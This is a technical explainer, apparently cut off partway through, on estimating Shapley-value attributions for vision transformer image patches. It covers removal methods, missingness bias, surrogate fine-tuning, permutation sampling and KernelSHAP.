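# Estimating Shapley values for vision transformers: trained explainers and sampling methods

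## Shapley values for image patches and the cost of exact calculation

Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the early 1950s, and machine learning researchers now use them to explain single predictions. For an image classifier, the participants are pieces of the image. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a photograph shows a dog, and 0.1 when the whole photograph is hidden. Shapley values divide the difference of 0.7 among the pieces, giving each piece a number for how much it raised or lowered the probability.

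The definition of a Shapley value is short, but calculating one exactly requires the classifier's output for every possible set of image patches. A vision transformer, now a standard kind of image classifier, typically divides an image into 196 patches, which gives 2^196 sets, too many to evaluate. Most research on the subject is therefore about estimating Shapley values.

### What a vision transformer does with an image

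The transformer is a neural network design from language processing, where its input is a sequence of words or word fragments. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch (three colour values per pixel) into a vector, the patch's token. The network adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks where the patch lies in the image. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence to collect information about the whole image.

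The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the "Base" size. Each layer begins with self-attention, the step that moves information between tokens. From every token the layer computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value (which has nothing to do with the value function below). It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to add up the value vectors. With the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write this as

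$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classification head takes the class token alone and converts it into a probability for each class.

After twelve layers have mixed the patches together, no single place in the network holds the contribution of a single patch. Attention weights already attach numbers to patches, but Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) warn in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that attention is only one component in a series of nonlinear operations and gives an incomplete picture of what a prediction depends on. Eggen and colleagues, who build explanations from attention weights, also accept that the weights do not directly determine the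 output. The alternative is to hide some patches and record how the predicted probability changes, without examining the inside of the network.

### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

Attribution means giving each part of an input a number for its influence on one prediction. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) begins with linear models, for which this is easy. A linear model's output is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a feature, so a feature's contribution is its own term, at least when the baseline is a feature value of zero. A vision transformer has no such separate terms, and what a patch adds depends on which other patches are visible. For example, a dog's ear may raise the probability of "dog" a lot when everything else is hidden, but barely change it when the rest of the head is visible.

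In game theory terms, a coalition is a set of patches left visible while the rest are absent. The value function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), here the model's probability for one chosen class when only the patches in S are visible. A model evaluation is one forward pass of the model on one coalition. It returns the probabilities for all classes, so explaining a second class for the same image needs no new evaluations.

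Chen and colleagues point out that a machine learning model becomes a game of this kind only once someone defines v. The model takes a whole image as input, so the definition has to specify what an "absent" patch is. It could be grey pixels, a blur, or a token that self-attention ignores. Each choice gives a different v and therefore different Shapley values, each correct for its own v.

Once v is settled, the Shapley value of patch i among a set D of d patches is

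$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in probability when patch i joins coalition S, called the patch's marginal contribution. The sum runs over every coalition that does not contain i, from the empty one to the one with all the other patches. The binomial coefficient is the number of these coalitions that have the same size as S, so dividing by it averages the contributions within that size. The factor 1/d then averages over the d possible sizes, 0 to d − 1.

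Every coalition size therefore gets the same total weight, however many coalitions have that size. When one of 196 patches is being scored, the empty coalition gets as much weight as all the coalitions of 98 patches together, and there are about 3 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 98 patches from the other 195.

Equivalently, the Shapley value of patch i is the average change in the probability when patch i is uncovered, taken over all orders of uncovering the patches one at a time. In a random order, patch i is equally likely to take any position, so each subset size gets equal total weight.

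This average has four desirable properties. Efficiency means that the Shapley values of all patches add up to the full-image value minus the empty-image value. Symmetry means that two patches get equal values if they make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them. The null-player property means that a patch gets zero if it never changes the value of any coalition. Linearity means that if v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, as when a classifier averages the probabilities of two networks, each patch's Shapley value is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values under those two functions. No other rule for dividing the total has all four properties. They justify this way of dividing the total for a given v, but not the choice of v itself.

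*Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a tutorial for the Python library shapiq, divides an image of random noise into nine patches and estimates their Shapley values for the top class from 50 evaluations, using a sampling method called KernelSHAP. Eight of the estimates are positive, the largest being 0.012. The ninth is −0.003, which suggests that its patch lowered the probability of the class. As efficiency requires, the nine estimates sum to 0.037, the difference in that probability between the full image and the empty image. KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up to this difference, so the correct total is no evidence that the individual estimates are accurate.

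### A game with three patches

Take an image of only three patches. A shows a dog's head, B its body and C a strip of lawn, and the class is "dog". Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Visible patches | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With d = 3, the formula gives weight 1/3 to joining the empty coalition, 1/6 to joining each of the two single patches, and 1/3 to joining the other two patches together. Patch A adds 0.5 to the empty image, 0.3 to B, 0.5 to C, and 0.3 to B and C together:

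$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.3)+\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac13(0.3)=0.4$$

Patch B adds 0.4 to the empty image, 0.2 to A, 0.4 to C, and 0.2 to A and C together:

$$\phi_B=\tfrac13(0.4)+\tfrac16(0.2)+\tfrac16(0.4)+\tfrac13(0.2)=0.3$$

Patch C adds nothing to any coalition, so its value is 0. The three values sum to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, as efficiency requires.

Leave-one-out takes much less computation than exact calculation. It removes one patch from the full image and records the drop in the model's output. The reverse method adds one patch to the empty image.

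| Patch | Added to the empty image | Shapley value | Removed from the full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The three columns differ because A and B provide some of the same evidence for a dog. The head alone adds 0.5 and the body alone adds 0.4, but together they add only 0.7, so the overlap is worth 0.2. Leave-one-out credits this 0.2 to neither patch, because when one is removed, the other still provides the shared evidence. Adding each patch alone to an empty image credits the full 0.2 to both, while the Shapley value gives half to each.

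The more redundant the parts of an image are, the more leave-one-out understates their importance. If the probability were 0.8 with the head alone, the body alone, or both, removing either would change nothing and both would score 0, although the prediction rests entirely on them. Their Shapley values would be 0.35 each. This matters in practice because a large object in a 196-patch image can cover dozens of patches, and hiding one leaves the rest visible.

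In the three-patch game, a patch's Shapley value is exactly halfway between the effect of adding it to the empty image and the effect of removing it from the full one. This holds whenever patches interact only in pairs, in which case exact values for 196 patches take 394 evaluations: each patch alone, each patch missing, the full image and the empty one. Vision transformers do not meet this condition. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactions among five or more players are largely negligible in tree-based models but remain strong in deep networks, including a vision transformer.

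### The number of coalitions

Each patch is either in a coalition or out of it, so d patches form 2^d coalitions. The sum for one patch has a term for each of the coalitions that exclude it, which are half of the total. Each term needs two evaluations, so the sum uses all 2^d coalitions, and the same evaluations can be reused for every other patch. The times in the last column below assume that evaluations run one after another and take a tenth of a second each, the example figure for one forward pass in *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026).

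| Patches | Evaluations | Time at 0.1 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | under a second |
| 9 | 512 | 51 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.8 hours |
| 196 | about 10⁵⁹ | about 3 × 10⁵⁰ years |

Hardware a million times faster would reduce the last exponent by six. Reordering the sum can't help either, as long as the model is a black box. Every coalition has a nonzero weight in the formula, so changing the model's output on any one of them changes the exact answer, and none can be left out.

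An algorithm that uses the network's internal structure can sometimes find exact Shapley values without evaluating every coalition. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that exact computation is #P-hard for general neural networks, so no known method is efficient in the worst case. Their algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output over whole groups of coalitions, and splits a group only where its bounds are too loose. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with the image divided into an 8 × 8 grid, it found the exact values in 34 seconds, despite there being 2⁶⁴ coalitions, because it detected that the value function was constant across many of them.

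This was a favorable case, and the results on tabular data are more modest. There, plain enumeration ran out of memory beyond 2²⁰ coalitions, while the new method computed exact values for up to 2²⁵. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not produce tight bounds. Exact calculation remains infeasible for a vision transformer with 196 patches.

Exact calculation is still possible when an image is divided coarsely. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) grouped the 144 patches of a vision transformer into 9 or 16 blocks and switched all the patches in a block on and off together. This gives less detailed explanations, because a sixteenth of an image may contain a dog's eye, its ear and some of the background. The value of a block also need not equal the sum of the values its patches would have had separately.

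Such games are most useful for testing estimators. The library described in *shapiq* (2024) stores the outputs for all coalitions of its games with up to 16 players, so researchers can measure how far an estimate falls from the exact Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) and Rundel and colleagues (2026) both test their estimators on vision transformer games with 16 players. Good accuracy on 16 blocks does not guarantee accuracy on 196 patches, where the only reference is another estimate from a very long sampling run.

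Exact calculation is infeasible with 196 patches, but approximation is reasonable because a single mid-sized coalition has a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so omitting it has no noticeable effect. A Shapley value is an average, so it can be estimated from a sample of coalitions. The sample need not grow with the number of coalitions, just as a poll of a large country need not be larger than a poll of a small one.

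### Sampling and amortization

Sampling methods estimate Shapley values for one image by evaluating the model on randomly drawn coalitions, and they start again for each new image. An estimator's bias is the difference between the true value and the average of its estimates over many runs. Its variance measures how widely the individual estimates scatter around that average. Chen and colleagues describe most sampling estimators as unbiased but random, so the main problem is variance, which more evaluations reduce.

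The number of evaluations needed depends on the accuracy required. The Shapley values of 196 patches sum to at most 1, so their average is at most about 0.005, and even small random errors can change the ranking of the patches. In 2022 Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 evaluations to converge for a vision transformer. Later estimators use evaluations more efficiently, but the amount of computation is still a problem. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about images. It says that an accurate KernelSHAP estimate can take thousands of forward passes per instance, which it calls impractical for such models.

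Amortization means doing most of the computation once, during training, so that each later explanation takes little compute. In the ViT Shapley method of Covert and colleagues, for example, a second network, the trained explainer, learns to estimate the Shapley values of all an image's patches in one forward pass. The explainer gives the same image the same answer every time, so, unlike with sampling, running it for longer does not average out the error. The error for that image is fixed and acts like a bias, though Chen and colleagues add that a fresh training run would produce somewhat different estimates.

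Whether to train an explainer or use sampling depends on how many images need explaining. For example, if sampling takes 100,000 evaluations per image and training takes as much computation as 100 million evaluations, the two methods require equal computation at 1,000 images. Training makes sense for a million images if the explainer is accurate enough on images outside its training set, while sampling is the better choice for a single image.

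## Removing patches from a vision transformer

Each way of removing patches gives a different value function, so researchers have to choose a removal method before they estimate Shapley values. More sampling brings an estimate closer to the Shapley values of the chosen function, but it can't correct for a poorly chosen removal method.

In the three-patch game above, the dog's head had a Shapley value of 0.4, its body 0.3 and the lawn 0. Suppose someone removes the lawn by painting it black, and the black square confuses the classifier. With only the head and body visible, the probability of "dog" drops from 0.8 to 0.5, while the other seven entries stay the same. The lawn now adds 0.3 when it joins the other two patches, a step with weight 1/3, so its Shapley value rises to 0.1. The head falls to 0.35 and the body to 0.25. The three values still sum to 0.7, so checking the total would not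 reveal that the lawn's credit comes only from the black square's effect on the classifier.

### Missingness bias

Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, and gave the results to ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, an older type of classifier that slides small filters over the image and needs a complete grid of pixels. With a random half of each image blacked out, its predictions shifted toward a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The black squares resemble a crossword grid, for example. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

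Other fill colors had similar effects. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but left some information in them, so the researchers could still roughly tell what many fully blurred images showed.

The bias also affects explanations. LIME is an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colors and compared the patches it ranked highest. The rankings for different colors agreed little more than random rankings would.

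A vision transformer of similar size did much better, even with blacked-out patches, but the problem remains. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a Base-size vision transformer on medical images. The model correctly found a tumor in one brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant regions and left the tumor visible.

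To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked images and on complete ones. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they separate. Here p holds the class frequencies on masked images and q those on complete images. Because the measure uses totals, it misses errors that cancel out. If masking turned ten tumors into "healthy" and ten healthy scans into "tumor", it would stay at zero.

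A model's developer can also deliberately manipulate its Shapley explanations. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes earlier work in which researchers could control a model's explanations by retraining it to behave differently only on unrealistic inputs.

### Ways to hide a patch

Vision transformers allow more kinds of removal than convolutional networks do, because they process a set of tokens.

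| Method | What the network has in place of the hidden patch |
|---|---|
| Zeroed pixels | a token computed from a blank patch, with its position embedding |
| Zeroed embedding | a token whose content is all zeros |
| Random replacement | a token computed from a patch of some other image |
| Mask token | one fixed vector, the same for every hidden patch |
| Dropped token | nothing |
| Attention masking | a token that no other token can read |

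The first four methods keep a token for the hidden patch, and the other tokens still attend to it. Random replacement at least uses realistic patches, but they bring their own content. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues) points out that a replacement value can accidentally raise the probability of another class. Since the probabilities sum to one, this lowers the probability of the class under study. Averaging over many replacements reduces the effect of such accidents but requires many more model evaluations.

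The mask token comes from language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words. It works only if the network was trained with the token and learned to treat it as missing input.

Dropping the tokens of hidden patches avoids having to choose what to replace those patches with. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, so both Jain and colleagues and Englebert and colleagues delete the hidden ones before the first layer. They do this after the network adds the position embeddings, so each remaining token keeps its position information. Each evaluation also takes less computation. With half of the 196 patches removed, 99 tokens remain instead of 197 (counting the class token), and self-attention makes about a quarter as many comparisons.

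### How attention masking works

Coalitions differ in size, and graphics processors work best on batches of inputs that all have the same length. Attention masking gives the same output as dropping tokens but keeps all 197 in place. Covert and colleagues change the softmax in every self-attention layer to

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}-(1-M)\cdot\infty}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

and multiply the result by V as before. M is a matrix of zeros and ones. Its column for token j contains ones if the token is visible and zeros if it is hidden, and the class token is always visible. In code, a very large number takes the place of infinity. The weight that token i gives to token j is then

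$$a_{ij}=\frac{m_j\,e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_l m_l\,e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for a visible token and 0 for a hidden one. A hidden token gets a weight of exactly zero and also disappears from the sum in the denominator.

Masking a token before the softmax also removes it from the denominator. Suppose the exponentials for three tokens are 4, 3 and 1, so the ordinary weights are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Masking the third token before the softmax gives 4/7, 3/7 and 0. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0, which sum to 0.875. The shortfall depends on the hidden patch, so the model still receives information about that patch.

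With the mask inside the softmax of every layer, hidden patches cannot influence visible ones at any depth. Before the first layer, each token depends only on its own patch and position. In the attention step, visible tokens receive information only from visible tokens, and normalization and the feed-forward network process each token separately. The same holds in every later layer, up to the classification head, which takes the final class token as input. Every layer needs the mask because the network still computes the hidden tokens, and any unmasked layer would mix them into the visible ones. Some vision transformers average all the final tokens instead of using the class token, and that average must exclude the hidden ones.

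It follows that the empty coalition has the same value for every image, since the class token is all that the network can use.

Attention masking guarantees that the content of hidden patches has no effect, but the prediction may still not make sense, because a network that has always received 196 patches may behave strangely when given 20. The removal experiment below shows that discarding tokens can cause missingness bias in heavily masked images, although *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the view that it causes none.

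### Fine-tuning a surrogate

The remedy is to give the network practice with missing patches. Covert and colleagues take a trained classifier f and fine-tune a copy of it, the surrogate g, on masked images. The surrogate's task is to reproduce the classifier's prediction for the whole image from the visible patches alone:

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

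Here x is a training image, S a random coalition and $x_S$ the visible patches. The training needs only the classifier's predictions, not labels.

To draw a coalition, they first choose its size, with every number from 0 to 196 equally likely, and then choose that many patches at random. This matches the Shapley formula, which gives every size the same weight. Tossing a coin for each patch would be simpler, but the number of visible patches would then have a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 7. About 95% of coalitions would have between 84 and 112 patches, and the surrogate would almost never be trained on nearly empty or nearly full images.

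What would a perfect surrogate learn? Fix the visible patches and consider all the images that contain them. The surrogate cannot tell these images apart, so it must give them all the same answer. Write $\bar f_y$ for the classifier's average probability for class y over these images. The expected loss is

$$\sum_y \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y\log f_y\bigr]-\sum_y \bar f_y\log g_y$$

The first sum does not involve g. The second part is smallest when $g_y=\bar f_y$ for every class, so the ideal surrogate returns the classifier's expected prediction given the visible patches. For example, if two equally common images share the visible patches and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, the ideal surrogate returns 0.6. When no patches are visible, it returns the average prediction over the dataset.

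The name and the idea come from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, who used a squared-error loss with the same optimum. The data manifold is the set of inputs that look like real data, and an on-manifold value function evaluates the model only on those inputs. They compared three value functions on handwritten digits by measuring the mean squared gap between each one and the full-image prediction. The gap was 0.0448 when they filled the hidden pixels from other digits, 0.0257 when a generative model filled them in, and 0.0121 for a surrogate. The gap can't reach zero because part of an image does not determine the prediction for the whole. The explained network was not a vision transformer, so these figures support the approach but don't show how well it works on 196 patches.

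### The removal experiment

In 2022 Covert and colleagues compared ways to remove patches from vision transformers. They used Base-size classifiers for ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints, normal or abnormal) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds). They tried five methods without fine-tuning: attention masking, masking after the softmax, zeroed pixels, zeroed embeddings and random replacement patches. They also fine-tuned two surrogates, one with attention masking and one with zeroed pixels. Then they removed more and more random patches and measured the KL divergence between the predictions for the full and masked images.

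With fewer than 25% of the patches missing, most methods changed the predictions only a little, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. When more patches were removed, the methods without fine-tuning began to diverge. The two fine-tuned versions performed about equally well, and better than the others at every level of removal.

So fine-tuning mattered more than the choice between these two removal methods. This makes sense because once a network has been trained on zeroed patches, a blank patch works as a mask token, a fixed sign that the patch is missing. The comparison somewhat favors the surrogates, since its metric is the quantity that fine-tuning minimizes. But top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the most probable class is correct, showed a similar pattern.

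These results are hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers need no retraining if the missing patches' tokens are dropped. They retrained a small vision transformer with half the patches missing and found that its top prediction changed about as often as the original's. Shapley values require a stricter test. If masking lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.6, the top class stays the same, but the value function changes by 0.35. Heavily masked images also matter more for Shapley values, which give all coalition sizes equal weight, so coalitions with more than a quarter of the patches missing make up about three quarters of the total. For both reasons, the case for fine-tuning is stronger when the goal is to estimate Shapley values.

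### Credit for correlated patches

An ideal surrogate uses the data to fill in removed patches, so a patch that the classifier ignores can still get credit. For example, a classifier might recognize parachutes by the canopy alone and ignore the sky. Parachutes in the training photographs usually appear with a lot of sky, so the surrogate should return a raised probability for "parachute" when given only patches of sky. The sky then earns a positive Shapley value, even though repainting it would not change the classifier's output. The null-player property still holds, but for the surrogate's value function.

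This makes actual explanations harder to interpret. Covert and colleagues found that their method often highlights the sky in parachute images, which they took as a sign that the classifier relies on the background. The classifier may well do so, but a surrogate could produce the same highlight solely from the correlation between sky and parachutes.

In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) argue that on-manifold methods depend too heavily on the data distribution and give unintuitive and misleading explanations.

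Frye and colleagues see the use of correlations as an advantage. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to hide its dependence on sex. The two versions gave the same prediction on 98.5% of the data. When the value function included unrealistic combinations of features, the Shapley value for sex dropped to zero in the fine-tuned version, which made it look unbiased. The on-manifold values, which are based on realistic combinations, were similar for both versions.

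The two sides are answering different questions. On-manifold values show which patches carry information about the prediction. Finding which patches the network actually uses in its computation requires a value function that breaks the correlations between patches, which means evaluating the network on unfamiliar inputs.

### Probability or logit

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three separate choices: how to remove features, which model output to study, and how to summarize the effects. The term "Shapley value" specifies only how the effects are summarized.

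For a classifier, the output is usually a probability or a logit, the unbounded score for a class before the final softmax. Covert and colleagues use the probability. *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2026) uses the logit and sets the value of the empty image to zero.

The choice between logits and probabilities affects how patches appear to interact. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "dog" and one other, whose logit stays at 0. The logit for "dog" starts at 0, and each of two patches adds 2 to it, so the patches don't interact on the logit scale. The probability of "dog", however, rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one patch and to 0.98 with both. Whichever patch comes second adds only 0.10, so the patches look largely redundant on the probability scale.

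Logits avoid this flattening near 0 and 1, but adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A patch could therefore shift every logit by the same amount and get a nonzero Shapley value on the logit scale without affecting any prediction.

A surrogate trained with the KL loss also suits probabilities better than logits, since its optimum is an average of probabilities. In the earlier example, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.3, the surrogate outputs 0.6, which corresponds to a logit of 0.41 (again with the other class at 0), while the two original logits average 0.67. Errors in probabilities and errors in logits are in different units, so they can't be compared directly across papers.

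### Whose Shapley values are they?

Someone who trains a surrogate usually still deploys the original classifier. Fan and colleagues object that an explainer trained with a surrogate "ultimately interprets the surrogate model rather than the model to be explained". Jain and colleagues had a similar worry about retraining in general, that what holds for the retrained network might not hold for the original.

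A perfect surrogate would output an average of the original classifier's predictions on real, complete images, so its output would describe the original classifier. As Frye and colleagues note, any two models that agree on all real data get the same on-manifold explanation. But no actual surrogate is perfect. It is trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible coalitions, and its errors directly affect the Shapley values.

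One way around the problem is to train the deployed classifier itself with random masking. With its ordinary training loss, it then learns to estimate the probability of each class given the visible patches, so it needs no surrogate. Covert and colleagues tried this on ImageNette and got results similar to those with a surrogate. Fan and colleagues also include masked images when training a classifier that produces its own explanations. Training with masking fully resolves the objection, but it doesn't help when a classifier is already in use and can't be retrained.

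Sridhar and colleagues propose a smaller intervention that leaves the network frozen. They replace its logits z for a masked image with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction matches the class predicted for the complete image. For ten classes, this means fitting only 110 numbers. Across medical images, text and tables, the correction often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, although retraining did best on the brain scans. They recommend a separate correction for each level of masking, which creates a small problem for Shapley values. When adding a patch moves the image to a different level, the correction also changes, and the patch's Shapley value includes the effect of that change.

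Anyone using a surrogate can measure how far it disagrees with the classifier, starting with complete images, where the classifier's own output is the right answer. This check is useful because only one in 197 of the coalitions drawn in fine-tuning shows the whole image, and by efficiency, any gap on the complete image carries over into the total of the Shapley values. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 and the surrogate gives it 0.91, the Shapley values explain a prediction 0.06 lower than the one the user received.

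The same comparison is harder to interpret on masked images, because a gap may come from the surrogate's errors or from the original classifier's missingness bias, which was the reason for training a surrogate.

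## Estimating the values by sampling

After choosing a value function, researchers must estimate 196 averages over about 10⁵⁹ coalitions from a limited number of model evaluations. Sampling methods differ in which coalitions they evaluate and how they compute Shapley values from the resulting probabilities.

### Permutation sampling

The most direct method uses the description of a Shapley value as an average over orders of uncovering the patches:

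1. Put the patches in a random order.
2. Starting from the empty image, uncover them one at a time and evaluate the model after each step.
3. Credit each patch with the change in probability when it appears.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each patch's credits.

Here are two orders for the three-patch game, in which A is the dog's head, B its body and C the lawn:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Sum |
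|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.7 |
| C, B, A | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The averages here are the exact Shapley values, but two random orders don't always give the exact values. Each of the six possible orders gives one of these two rows of credits, depending only on whether the head comes before the body. If both random orders put the head before the body, which happens a quarter of the time, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.2.

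Every row sums to 0.7 because the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the estimates satisfy efficiency after any number of orders.

With 196 patches, one order takes 195 evaluations, not counting the empty and full images, which all orders share. It gives one marginal contribution per patch. If a patch's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 from order to order, the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.02/√100 = 0.002, which is large compared with Shapley values that average at most 0.005. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 would take 1,600 orders, or 312,000 evaluations.

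### KernelSHAP as a regression

In permutation sampling, each evaluation affects the credits of only two patches: the one that has just appeared and the next one. KernelSHAP uses every evaluation for all the patches at once. It approximates the value function with an additive model, in which a visible patch i always contributes the same amount $\beta_i$:

$$u(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

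As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the problem, the amounts should minimize a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions except the empty and full ones:

$$\min_\beta\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\bigl(u(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The efficiency constraint requires the $\beta_i$ to add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$. It replaces the two missing coalitions. The formula would give these coalitions infinite weight, which means the model must fit them exactly.

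The solution to this problem is exactly the set of Shapley values. To see why, consider moving a little credit from patch j to patch i. The total stays the same, so the constraint still holds, and at the best fit no such move can reduce the error. Only coalitions that contain one of the two patches are affected. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta_i-\beta_j=\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{d-2}{|T|}^{-1}\Bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\Bigr]$$

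Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. All the differences between patches are therefore correct, and the constraint makes the total correct, so each $\beta_i$ must equal $\phi_i$.

In the three-patch game, the six coalitions in the sum all have weight 1/3, and the best-fitting coefficients are 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The fitted model predicts a probability of 0.5 for the head alone, although the true value is 0.6, because an additive model can't represent the overlap between head and body. The coefficients still equal the Shapley values exactly, but a poor fit makes the estimates noisier when KernelSHAP has only a sample of coalitions.

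The sampled version draws n coalitions with probabilities proportional to μ and gives them equal weight in the regression. Write each coalition as a vector z of 196 ones and zeros, and let

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_kz_k^\top,\qquad \hat b=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\bigl(v(z_k)-v(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Each entry of $\hat A$ is the fraction of the sampled coalitions that contain a given pair of patches. Each entry of $\hat b$ adds up the gains over the empty image for the coalitions with a given patch, and divides by n. The solution is

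$$\hat\beta=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(D)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. Without the constraint, the answer would be $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$, and the fraction corrects its total. Solving a system of 196 equations takes very little time, so nearly all the cost is in the model evaluations.

It is hard to establish whether this estimator is unbiased, because it multiplies one random quantity by the inverse of another. Covert and Lee built a provably unbiased version by replacing $\hat A$ with its exact expected value, which doesn't depend on the model. On four datasets, this version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as standard KernelSHAP to reach the same error, while the standard version's bias was negligible.

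The reason is easiest to see when the value function is additive. If one patch appears too often in the sample, both $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ reflect this, and the effect cancels. Standard KernelSHAP is then exact as soon as the sampled coalitions determine a unique solution. If we use the expected value instead of $\hat A$, this sampling error affects only $\hat b$ and stays in the estimate.

### The sizes of the sampled coalitions

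The probability of drawing a coalition of size k is proportional to the number of such coalitions times the weight of each. The binomial coefficients cancel, leaving 1/(k(196 − k)). These terms sum to 0.0597 over sizes 1 to 195, so the probability of drawing a coalition with one visible patch is (1/195)/0.0597, or 8.6%.

| Visible patches | Share of KernelSHAP's draws, per size | Share if all sizes were equally likely |
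|---|---|---|
| 1 or 195 | 8.6% | 0.51% |
| 10 or 186 | 0.90% | 0.51% |
| 50 or 146 | 0.23% | 0.51% |
| 98 | 0.17% | 0.51% |

About half of all draws have at most ten patches visible or at most ten hidden. There are only 196 coalitions with a single visible patch, so a run of 100,000 draws would contain each about 44 times. A program can store the first result and reuse it, but the repeats add no information.

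According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024), the widely used SHAP software library avoids wasting evaluations. When the budget is large enough to cover all coalitions of some size, the library evaluates each of them once and samples only from the remaining sizes.

### Paired sampling

Covert and Lee also proposed evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other patches. The two have the same probability under KernelSHAP's distribution, so pairing them doesn't change what the regression estimates.

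Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, rewrite the paired regression in a way that helps explain its accuracy. For each pair, it fits the additive model to

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(D)-v(D\setminus S)\bigr]$$

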